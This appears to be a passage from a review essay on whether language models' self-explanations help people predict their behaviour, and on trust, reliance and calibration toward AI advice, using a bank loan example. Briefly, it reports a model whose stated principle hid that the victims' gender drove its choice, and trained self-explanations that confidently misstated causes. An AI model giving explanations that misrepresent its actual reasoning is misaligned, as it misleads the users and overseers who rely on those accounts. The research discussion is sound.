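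For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write six or ten follow-up questions. A reader then decided whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. To reduce disagreement, they told readers to stick to the explanation where it was relevant and use their own general knowledge only to fill gaps. They discarded follow-ups for which the explanation implied no answer, then calculated *simulation precision*:

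precision = (1/|C\*|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

Here C\* is the set of remaining follow-ups, h(x′) is the answer the reader infers for follow-up x′, and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. The bracketed term is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If a reader can infer answers to six of ten follow-ups, and five of those match the model's answers, precision is 5/6, or about 83%.

An explanation can have high precision but apply to very few cases. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured *simulation generality*, which is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in C\*. "Humans do not consume meat" has higher generality than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to more varied questions. Generality and precision were almost uncorrelated.

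On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. It made little difference whether the model wrote its reasoning before the answer (*chain of thought*) or explained its answer afterwards (a *post-hoc* explanation). On a second task, choosing which of two replies people preferred, precision ranged from 85% to 93%.

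Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well readers would have done without the explanations, so these figures can't show whether the explanations improved predictions. The models got 76% of StrategyQA's original questions right. If the follow-ups were about as easy, a reader who knew the facts could have predicted roughly three quarters of the models' answers without any explanation. But the explanations clearly affected what readers expected. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it hadn't chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

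People also rated how *plausible* each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and coherent it seemed. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.01 with precision, although different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.39. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not help its users predict it.

### Do self-explanations help people?

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to 50 StrategyQA questions and asked them to predict its answers to follow-up questions, first without GPT-4's explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions in each phase, that is about 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be due to chance. Participants' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

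Participants' written reasons help explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up, but not when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a plausible detail led people away from a correct prediction. One participant noted that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

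The results depended heavily on the kind of follow-up question. Explanations changed participants' accuracy by −2 to 1 point on follow-ups written by language models. They raised it by 2 to 6 points on follow-ups that the researchers produced through specific kinds of edits, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding background facts. Without explanations, participants correctly predicted 76% of GPT-4's answers when the follow-up added background facts, but only 36% when it reversed an assumption in the original question. A study that used only one kind of follow-up could have reached a different conclusion about the same explanations.

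Hong and Roth gave a similar task to two language models acting as judges, and explanations improved the judges' accuracy far more than they improved people's. The weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 31 points and the stronger judge's by about 15. The procedure may partly explain the gap between judges and people, because the judges could decline to answer when they found no basis for a prediction, while people had to guess every time. If a declined question counted as a miss, explanations could have raised the judges' scores partly by making them answer more often.

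### Larger tests with models as predictors

The largest positive result comes from Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most of the cases came from real tables of data, such as patient records and employee profiles, and the models gave one of two answers to each. The second case in each pair was another real case that differed from the first in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the answers, with and without the tested models' explanations of them.

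Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Because a predictor that already scores 90% can gain at most 10 points, Mayne and colleagues also divided each gain by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The loan officer who went from 60% to 75% gained 15 of a possible 40 percentage points, a normalized gain of 37.5%. Explanations from the 18 models produced normalized gains of 11% to 37%.

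In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again, and would have missed that the victims' gender affected the choice.

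An explanation can also improve predictions by providing information about the task rather than the model, such as by reminding the predictor of a relevant fact. Mayne and colleagues checked for this by using explanations from other models that had given the same answer. Those helped less than the model's own explanations, even when the other model was more capable, which suggests that self-explanations contain information specific to the model.

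Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used questions about short Wikipedia passages to test how much of an explanation's benefit is specific to the model that wrote it. Llama-3's chains of thought helped a language model predict Llama-3's answers, raising its accuracy by 24 points, but they also raised its accuracy at predicting other models' answers by an average of 18 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information useful for predicting any of the models.

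In this study, chain of thought produced gains of 18 to 24 points across three models, compared with 3 to 4 for post-hoc explanations. Chen and colleagues had found little difference between the two, as had Hong and Roth's StrategyQA study. The passages may explain the different result, because some questions had no answer in the passage and a chain of thought could reveal that. In one case, it showed that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but not the Office of Eastern Medicine in the question, and the predictor correctly switched from a made-up founding date to "no answer".

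Explanations that list important parts of the input also varied widely in how much they improved accuracy. Quoting the most influential sentence raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, while naming the most influential word had almost no effect. When a language model rewrote the selected evidence as a more fluent sentence, the gain was only about 2 points.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reached a less favourable result with open-ended prompts, many from real conversations. The test was to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a surprising behaviour in a model's responses. An AI agent looked for these behaviours, then edited the prompts to find out what caused them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses, but in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min"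 to "a" and "b". Because the researchers sampled repeatedly, one unusual response couldn't decide the answer.

The researchers also trained models to explain their own behaviour. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help predictors.

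The difference in setting may explain some of the conflict with Mayne and colleagues' results, although they tested models that hadn't had this training. A patient record has a short list of features and the model gives one of two answers, so an explanation that names the important features covers most of what could change. An ordinary conversation prompt has no such list, and the cause of a behaviour may be as easy to overlook as a parameter name. Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviour because it was unexpected, and their wrong options were causes plausible enough that the agent had tested them. Self-explanations may be useful for routine decisions but fail on the unusual ones that people most want explained.

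Findings about models' self-knowledge also conflict. Karvonen and colleagues trained pairs of models on identical records of one model's behaviour, and that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other did. Mayne and colleagues had inferred an advantage in self-prediction from the quality of written explanations. Predicting behaviour and explaining it are different abilities, so both results could be right.

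### What a model judge can't stand in for

Chen and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could replace human readers before relying on it. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On StrategyQA, agreement was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.50 among people, but the researchers still used people for the main results. On the preference task, the figures were 0.30 and 0.27, and they used GPT-4. Human readers agreed so little on that task that matching them is weak evidence of a good judge.

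In Hong and Roth's StrategyQA study, by contrast, the judge made the same yes/no prediction as people only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues asked what an explanation implied, which is largely reading comprehension, whereas Hong and Roth asked what GPT-4 would answer. People could draw on their own ideas about how such a system behaves, and a judge may not share those ideas even if it reads explanations as people do.

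*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* measured their gains only with model judges. These results show that the explanations contain information a capable reader can use, but not whether a loan officer would read a page of reasoning to the end, notice the one sentence that bears on the next applicant, and remember it the following week.

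## What makes trust appropriate

A loan officer who could predict every recommendation the bank's model will make would still have to decide which ones to follow. Most people would say the decision depends on the officer's trust in the model. Researchers have used "trust" to mean several different things, and an explanation can change one without changing the others.

### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

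In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness a user perceives. They also distinguish both of these from trust and from the behaviour that may follow. The table applies these distinctions to the bank.

| Notion | What it is | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | A property of the system: how well it can do what its user needs | The model gets 80 of 100 applications right |
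| Perceived trustworthiness | The user's estimate of that property | The officer thinks it gets about 95 right |
| Trust | An attitude: the expectation that the system will serve the user well where a failure would do harm | The officer feels safe letting the model settle cases for which the officer will take the blame |
| Reliance | Behaviour: acting on the system's output | The officer follows 90 of its 100 recommendations |

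The definition of trust as an attitude comes from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Other definitions place trust later in this chain. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) describes the literal meaning of trust as the degree to which the user agrees with the model, which is nearly the same as reliance.

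Lee and See keep trust separate from behaviour because workload and self-confidence also affect what people do. A researcher who measures trust by counting how often the loan officer follows the model could mistake the effect of a heavier workload for a change in the officer's attitude.

Trust also requires that the user have something to lose. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task doesn't measure trust. They looked at seven text datasets that researchers often use to study explanations and judged that only two or three involved enough work and risk for the question to be meaningful.

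### Where they come apart

People can overestimate or underestimate a system. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system, even though the system was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated a system at first, and other research in which they underestimated one after seeing it fail.

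People can also trust a machine without relying on it. An operator may have no time to switch it on, or setting it up may take more effort than it saves. A loan officer who trusts the model may still want to decide a very large loan personally because a mistake would be costly.

In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) describe students who relied on AI without trusting it. They interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each while the students compared human and AI answers to electrical engineering questions. The students said they trusted teaching assistants' expertise but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI's answers but used it because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student called it "terrible at math" but said it was the only option when they were stuck at 2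 a.m.

A study of eight volunteers can show that this pattern exists, but not how common it is. The researchers learned about reliance from what students said and which answers they preferred, not from observing them use AI for their coursework. Interviews can't easily distinguish heavy use from reliance, since a student may ask an AI constantly but check every answer. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that lowering people's trust in a poor system will stop them from using it.

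### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms for how well trust fits a system. *Calibration* is the match between trust and the system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities leads to misuse, meaning that people rely on the system when they shouldn't, and trust that falls short of them leads to disuse. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a system gets much worse and its user trusts it only slightly less, resolution is poor. *Specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function of the system (functional specificity) or changes as its capability varies from moment to moment (temporal specificity).

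Suppose 50 of the bank's 100 applicants are salaried and 50 are self-employed, and the model is right about 48 of the salaried applicants but only 32 of the self-employed ones. If an officer expects it to be right about 80% of the time in both groups, the officer's trust is well calibrated overall but has no resolution, because it is the same for both groups. Temporal specificity would matter if a recession made past repayments a poor guide to future ones. The officer's trust should then fall, and recover once the engineers have retrained the model.

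People can match their trust to how automation behaves, to some extent. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently. A small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. But an industrial controller is a separate device with its own job, while nothing on the loan officer's screen separates the applicants the model handles well from those it handles badly.

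### More trust can make decisions worse

Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust". One of their examples of too much trust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who didn't intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. As an example of too little trust, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

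An explanation could easily make the loan officer more trusting and less effective. Suppose that without explanations the officer follows 70 of the model's 80 right recommendations and overrides 12 of its 20 wrong ones, which makes 82 good decisions. With explanations, the officer follows 78 of the right ones but overrides only 2 of the wrong ones. The number of recommendations followed rises from 78 to 96, but the number of good decisions falls from 82 to 80. An evaluation that measured only trust would probably count these explanations as a success. Löfström and colleagues make the general point that an explanation method could produce high trust but lower appropriate trust.

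Explanations can also help by reducing trust. If feature importance shows that a refusal rests on missed payments, an officer who knows about the applicant's hospital stay has reason to doubt it. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) write in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that researchers recognise that explanations can reveal wrong predictions as well as support right ones, but tend to return to the aim of increasing trust when they speak in general terms.

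Part of the trouble is that "distrust" has two meanings. Lee and See use it for trust that falls short of a system's capabilities, so distrust in their sense is always a mistake. Jacovi and colleagues use it for a user's belief that the system may not act in their interest, which leads them to refuse to depend on it. That belief can be correct, and Jacovi and colleagues call the distrust *warranted* when the system's lack of trustworthiness causes it.

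### Warranted trust and contracts

Trust can match a system's capabilities by luck. Jacovi and colleagues therefore ask what caused the trust, and also what exactly the person trusts the system to do. They call the second thing a *contract*, borrowing an idea from philosophers who analyse trust between people as trust that someone will keep a commitment. Their definitions fit together as follows:

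- A model is *trustworthy* to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
- A person *trusts* the model to that contract if they perceive it as trustworthy in this respect and accept being vulnerable to what it does.
- The trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the model's ability to keep the contract could change the person's trust.

The bank's model might have one contract to predict repayment correctly, another to treat men and women alike, and a third to keep applicants' data private. A good record on the first doesn't warrant trust in the second. When people don't state the contract, they may also be judging by different standards. Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues found in *Trustworthy enough?* that people's assessments of medical agents built on language models differed partly because they had different benchmarks for trustworthiness.

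Contracts also help explain Pal and colleagues' interviews with students. The students didn't trust the AI to be right, but they seem to have trusted it not to embarrass them. They trusted teaching assistants to be right, but not to spare them embarrassment. On this reading, the gap between trust and reliance is smaller than it looks, because the interviews compared trust under one contract with behaviour that depended on another.

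Jacovi and colleagues illustrate trust in a model's correctness with a model that has two possible outputs and is right only half the time. An explanation then shows that the model is more likely to be right about some kinds of case than others. A credit-scoring model, for instance, might do better on certain groups of people. The user can now trust the model on those cases, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that this kind of trust depends on whether users can see the patterns that separate right outputs from wrong ones. Seeing these patterns is close to knowing the error boundary that Bansal and colleagues studied. The example also makes it harder to treat trustworthiness as a property of the system, since only what the user could see changed. Jacovi and colleagues respond by counting the explanation as part of the system and saying that it makes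 the AI more trustworthy.

Jacovi and colleagues identify two sources of warranted trust. *Intrinsic* trust comes from following the model's real reasoning and finding that it matches one's idea of good reasoning. *Extrinsic* trust comes from evidence about the model's behaviour, such as test results, a track record or an expert's opinion. Extrinsic trust is only as good as the evaluation behind it. For example, testing a model on salaried applicants gives little evidence of how it will perform on self-employed ones. Explanations mainly support intrinsic trust, which people may or may not need.

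Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model better or worse, and measuring it again. An experiment in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) came close to this, although its purpose was to check a questionnaire. In it, 1,485 people watched videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, each of which either worked well or failed. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and the ratings for the car were similar. So people's trust responded to how well the systems worked, but the failures were obvious, unlike those of a loan model that gets one in three self-employed applicants wrong. The bad chatbot claimed, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown.

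The proposed test could also give the wrong answer in a short experiment. Suppose the officer's trust rests on two years of good results. If the bank secretly replaced the model with a worse one overnight, the officer would trust it just as much the next morning. But the officer would have trusted the model less if it had been worse all along, and that is surely what should count. A fair version of the test must give people time to notice the change.

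### Testing the definitions

Suppose a loan officer trusts a good model because its screens look professional. Jacovi and colleagues use a similar case and point out that well-designed interfaces and good models tend to go together because a large budget pays for both. Even if the officer's trust matches the model's capability perfectly and the model always performs as expected, the trust is unwarranted, because it would have been just as high if the model had been poor. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can therefore be appropriate without being warranted.

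The case is realistic. Lee and See report that in a survey of more than 1,400 people, the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as fast responses, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. In another study, a research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of its author and less so with an informal one.

If good interfaces tend to accompany good models, the officer has some evidence for trusting the model, but it is weak and stays the same when the model gets worse. A certificate from an auditor who would have failed a bad model is better evidence, even though the auditor, like the interface designer, didn't build the model. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) similarly holds that a cue from outside the model's development can be a good one if it supports a conclusion about the model's ability, intended benefit or process.

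Sociologists often consider trust between people justified if the trusted person didn't betray it. By that standard, the officer with the professional-looking screens has done nothing wrong. Jacovi and colleagues rightly reject this standard for AI, because it would make an officer's trust in a very reliable loan model unjustified whenever a borrower happened to default, and would excuse an officer who trusted a bad model and got lucky.

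An officer's trust can be right on average but wrong for each group of applicants. For example, an officer might expect the model to be right about 90% of self-employed applicants and 70% of salaried ones, when the real figures are 64% and 96%. With 50 applicants in each group, both the expected and real accuracy average 80%. But the officer accepts recommendations on self-employed applicants with little thought, including 18 wrong ones, and spends hours checking salaried applicants, where there are only 2 mistakes to find.

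Overall calibration does not show this, so Lee and See's other two terms are needed. The account of warranted trust identifies it only if the contract is narrow enough. The officer may be warranted in trusting the model to get about 80 in 100 applications right, but not in trusting it to be reliable about the self-employed. The second kind of trust matters far more to someone deciding one application at a time.

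The hardest case is a model that is more likely to be right than the officer whenever they disagree, whatever the kind of application. Following all 100 recommendations then gives 80 good decisions, and the officer has no way to do better. Overriding ten at random would, on average, undo eight right recommendations and correct two wrong ones, leaving 74 good decisions. Yet if appropriate reliance means following right advice and overriding wrong advice, the officer who follows every recommendation has overrelied 20 times.

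It seems wrong to blame the officer for mistakes that nobody in that position could have detected. Lee and See allow that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate even though it will produce some wrong outcomes, but Löfström and colleagues say that total trust is adequate only if a model is 100% accurate. Both can be right, because reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude. The officer should follow every recommendation while believing that about one in five is wrong.

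That belief is still useful even if it never leads the officer to override anything. It gives the officer a reason to ask an applicant for more documents, and the bank a reason to set money aside for defaults. It should also keep the officer alert to changes in the model's performance. Staying alert is hard when a machine is nearly always right. Lee and See describe experiments in which people who had other tasks often missed failures in reliable automation, while people who only had to monitor it caught almost all of them. In a flight simulation, taking over the monitoring by hand for ten minutes made people substantially better at detecting later failures.

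The model's superior accuracy doesn't show whether it fulfils its other contracts. A loan officer could sensibly follow its repayment predictions while doubting that it treats men and women alike.

### Is distrust just low trust?

Lee and See put trust and distrust on one scale. Others treat them as separate dimensions, so a person can be high or low on both. Visser and colleagues trace this view to a 1998 work by Lewicki, McAllister and Bies. It describes low trust as the absence of hope and confidence, and high distrust as the presence of suspicion and wariness.

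The best argument for treating trust and distrust as separate dimensions is that a low trust score can reflect either a lack of trust or active distrust. A newly hired loan officer has no reason to trust or distrust the model, while a colleague who has seen it repeatedly reject good applicants has good reason to distrust it. Both would give it a low trust score, but the new officer needs information about the model, and the colleague may need a better model.

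Some statistical evidence also supports treating trust and distrust as separate. Scharowski and colleagues found that a model with a factor for each fitted answers to the most widely used trust questionnaire much better than a one-factor model. The two factors were strongly but not perfectly opposed, with a correlation of −0.70. Positive emotions had a correlation of 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, those two correlations should have been about the same size.

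The single scale can still be defended despite these results. The questionnaire's original developers treated trust and distrust as opposites because they had found a correlation of about −0.95 between them. All of its distrust questions are worded negatively and all of its trust questions positively. People sometimes misread or overlook negative wording, and Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that this alone can make a set of questions look like two factors. Even their two-factor model missed one of the usual standards for a good fit. In their experiment, the bad chatbot lowered average trust by about 2.6 points and raised average distrust by 2.5, as would be expected if the two were opposites.

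Their example of someone with both high trust and high distrust is a person who happily lets a chatbot write poems but double-checks its scientific references. That person has high trust for one task and low trust for another, a difference already covered by Lee and See's concept of functional specificity. Researchers can record it on a single scale by asking about each task separately.

The new officer and the disillusioned one are harder to tell apart on the single scale. Researchers could distinguish them by measuring a second attitude or by asking how sure each officer is. The new officer would say "I don't know", while the disillusioned officer would be confident that the model is poor.

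Visser and colleagues acknowledge that few empirical studies have addressed the debate. They cite a 2004 study of websites offering expert advice, in which people's general tendency to distrust was a better predictor of how risky they thought a site was than their general tendency to trust. For AI, a useful test would be whether distrust helps predict which recommendations people check or override when researchers already know how much those people trust the system for that task and how sure they are. If it doesn't, one scale is enough for evaluating explanations, provided researchers count a justified fall in trust as a success.

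## How studies measure trust, reliance and their fit to the system

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it and reliance by recording what they do. These measurements can show whether an explanation increased trust or reliance. To find out whether the increase was warranted, researchers also have to compare it with how well the system performs.

### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, contains twelve statements, such as "I can trust the system" and "I am wary of the system". People rate each one from 1 to 7, and researchers often reverse the ratings for the negative statements and average all twelve into a single score. Hoffman and colleagues made a shorter scale for explainable AI, taking most of its items from one Cahour and Forzy had used to study cruise control. One of its statements is that the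 user can count on the tool to be correct all the time.

A loan officer who strongly agrees with that statement is mistaken, because the bank's model gets one application in five wrong. But agreeing still raises the officer's trust score, so an officer with the highest possible score trusts the model too much.

The right score is also hard to determine. If the officer's ratings average 5.6 out of 7, which is 80% of the maximum, researchers can't infer that the officer expects the model to be right 80% of the time, because a stricter colleague with the same expectation might average 4. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing people's scores for a good system and a bad one, as Scharowski and colleagues did with their chatbots. The comparison shows whether trust responds to quality, but not whether either group trusted its system the right amount.

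A single score also hides differences between cases. For example, an officer may trust the model more on salaried applicants than on self-employed ones. A score taken at the end of a session can't show how trust changed during the session. Hoffman and colleagues found that none of the scales they reviewed treated trust as a process, and they recommended repeating some of the questions, for instance after each recommendation or explanation.

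### Rating trust case by case

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions. Each assessment consisted of a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. After each image, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. They also filled in a 30-item trust questionnaire before and after the full set of images.

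Sliders make the comparison with the system easier because estimated and actual accuracy are in the same units. But participants barely distinguished between the three ratings, whose pairwise correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. Asking about trust in a single prediction may be another way of asking how accurate it seems.

The study mainly tested whether telling people about an AI's limitations helps them calibrate their trust in it. Participants received one of five introductions. The fullest showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's output, even though the lesion was the same. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five different sets of cases, then measured how far each person's trust was from several benchmarks, such as the AI's accuracy on the 15 cases the person had seen.

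| What explained the variation | Calibration of the final questionnaire | Calibration of case-by-case trust | Calibration of accuracy estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The set of 15 cases | 12.4% | 30.6% | 33.1% |
| The introduction | 1.5% | 3.2% | 3.1% |

Compared with the most basic introduction, disclosing limitations made a significant difference to the case-by-case ratings against three of the six benchmarks for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. It had no reliable effect on questionnaire responses. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people encountered mattered more than what the researchers told them.

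The table overstates how much people responded to those cases, though. If everyone reported 70% trust regardless of what they saw, people whose AI got 70% of their cases right would be perfectly calibrated, while people whose AI got 50% right would be off by 20 points. The set of cases would then explain all the variation in calibration, even though nobody's trust had responded to anything. In the ratings of trust and accuracy before comparison with benchmarks, the set of cases explained only 6% to 7% of the variation and the introduction about 5%.

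The large figures are still a useful warning that, with only 15 cases, the same level of trust can count as too high or too low depending on which cases the researchers happened to draw. Participants also made no decisions about the lesions, so the study can't show whether anyone would have relied on the AI appropriately.

### Counting what people follow

The simplest behavioural measure is the *agreement fraction*, the share of decisions in which a person's final choice matches the AI's advice. The *switch fraction* is the share in which a person changes an initial decision after seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis found each measure in 8 of the 22 studies they reviewed. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers use agreement to measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance, although these are different concepts.

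Neither fraction takes account of whether the advice was right. To see why that matters, suppose that three loan officers, P, Q and R, each decide the same 100 applications with the model's help. The only options are to approve or refuse, so overriding a wrong recommendation always produces a correct decision and overriding a right one always produces a mistake:

correct decisions = right recommendations followed + wrong recommendations overridden

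| | P | Q | R | Someone who always follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 90 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Right recommendations followed, out of 80 | 72 | 64 | 64 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 20 | 18 | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 78 | 68 | 80 |

Q agrees with the model least often but makes more correct decisions than P or R. R makes the fewest correct decisions, although R follows 80 recommendations from a model that is 80% accurate and so meets the standard that people should follow a model as often as it is right. R follows 80% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones, and could have done equally well by overriding 20 recommendations at random.

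P can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones either, and follows 90% of each. P does better than R only because P overrides at random less often, so the overrides do less harm.

Q follows 80% of the model's correct recommendations but only 30% of its wrong ones, which takes knowledge of where the model fails. Yet Q makes two fewer correct decisions than someone who follows every recommendation. Of Q's 30 overrides, 14 corrected a mistake and 16 introduced one. With two options, overriding helps only when the model is more likely to be wrong than right on that case, and the model was wrong in slightly less than half of the cases Q overrode.

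The bank cares most about final accuracy, but this measure favours someone who always follows the model, even if they know nothing about it. Overreliance, the share of wrong recommendations that a person follows, favours Q. It would favour an officer who always did the opposite of what the model recommended even more, though that officer would make only 20 correct decisions. Underreliance, the share of right recommendations that a person rejects, favours following everything. Researchers therefore need both rates, but don't always report both. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance.

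### A gain in accuracy without better judgment

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) defines "appropriate reliance" as making a correct final decision. By that definition, P relies more appropriately than R. The paper also reports what people did with right and wrong advice separately, and this analysis gives a quite different impression of the same explanations.

In one experiment, 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and advice from GPT-5.1, which was right on 75% of the listings. Half the participants also saw written explanations. Separately, half saw the AI's verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, along with its overall verdict.

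| | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Without separate verdicts | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| With separate verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about 3 percentage points, a statistically significant gain on the test planned in advance. All of the gain came from people accepting right advice more often. They overrode wrong advice slightly less often, but that drop could easily be due to chance. The effect of explanations on following advice didn't differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so there was no good evidence that explanations helped people distinguish right advice from wrong.

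The separate verdicts made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, this raised accuracy slightly, but not significantly. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had reacted in the same way, their accuracy would have fallen slightly.

Showing people the photograph and specification verdicts affected their decisions mainly when the two verdicts agreed. On those listings, people overrode 25% of the AI's wrong advice when they saw the verdicts, compared with 37.5% when they didn't. Agreement was no reason for extra confidence, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, which might have prompted people to look harder, showing them made almost no difference.

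Even participants who saw both explanations and separate verdicts were right only 66.9% of the time, when following every recommendation would have made them right 75% of the time. Across the experiment, overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. An evaluator who wanted only to raise these participants' accuracy could therefore have recommended almost anything that made the AI more persuasive.

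### Comparing decisions before and after advice

Following right advice isn't always evidence of reliance. P followed 72 right recommendations but might have made most of those decisions anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people make a decision, see the advice, and then decide again. They count only cases in which the advice differs from the person's first decision, and calculate two rates:

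relative AI reliance = times the person switched to right advice / times the first decision was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right decision despite wrong advice / times the first decision was right and the advice was wrong

They leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. If an officer and the model both favour refusal and the officer refuses, nobody can tell whether the officer relied on the model.

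The earlier counts for P, Q and R don't include first decisions, so they aren't enough to calculate these rates. Suppose that all three officers first decided alone and made the same decisions, 72 of them correct. The officers and the model were both right about 56 applications and both wrong about 4. Only the model was right about 24, and only the officers were right about 16. When the model agreed with the officers, they kept their decision.

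| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice, out of 24 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Kept a right decision despite wrong advice, out of 16 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| Relative AI reliance | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Relative self-reliance | 13% | 88% | 25% |

These rates show a weakness in Q that the earlier table didn't. Q followed 64 right recommendations, but 56 of them matched what Q already thought. When Q was wrong and the model was right, Q usually ignored the recommendation. P had the opposite problem and gave up nearly every correct decision when the model's recommendation was different.

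The rates depend heavily on the first decisions. If Q had initially been wrong on 40 of the applications that the model got right, the same 64 would include 24 switches out of a possible 40, giving Q a relative AI reliance of 60%. A study that records only final decisions can't distinguish these two versions of Q.

Most researchers now ask participants for a first decision before showing them the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies did so in at least one experiment, and about half used Schemmer and colleagues' rates. However, Ventura and colleagues cite earlier evidence that committing to a first decision reduces overreliance. The loan officer sees the application and the recommendation together, so an experiment that asks for a first decision may underestimate how common overreliance is at the bank.

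Schemmer and colleagues used their rates to test LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that most influenced an AI's verdict on whether a hotel review was genuine or fake. About 100 people saw the explanations and 100 saw only the AI's verdicts. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers selected 16 reviews, half of which it got wrong, so that everyone would receive plenty of wrong advice.

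| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Participants who saw explanations more often switched to the AI's advice when it was correct, though the difference was borderline statistically significant. Their answers to four questions about trust, such as whether the AI was trustworthy, were almost the same as other participants'. Researchers using only the questionnaire would have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

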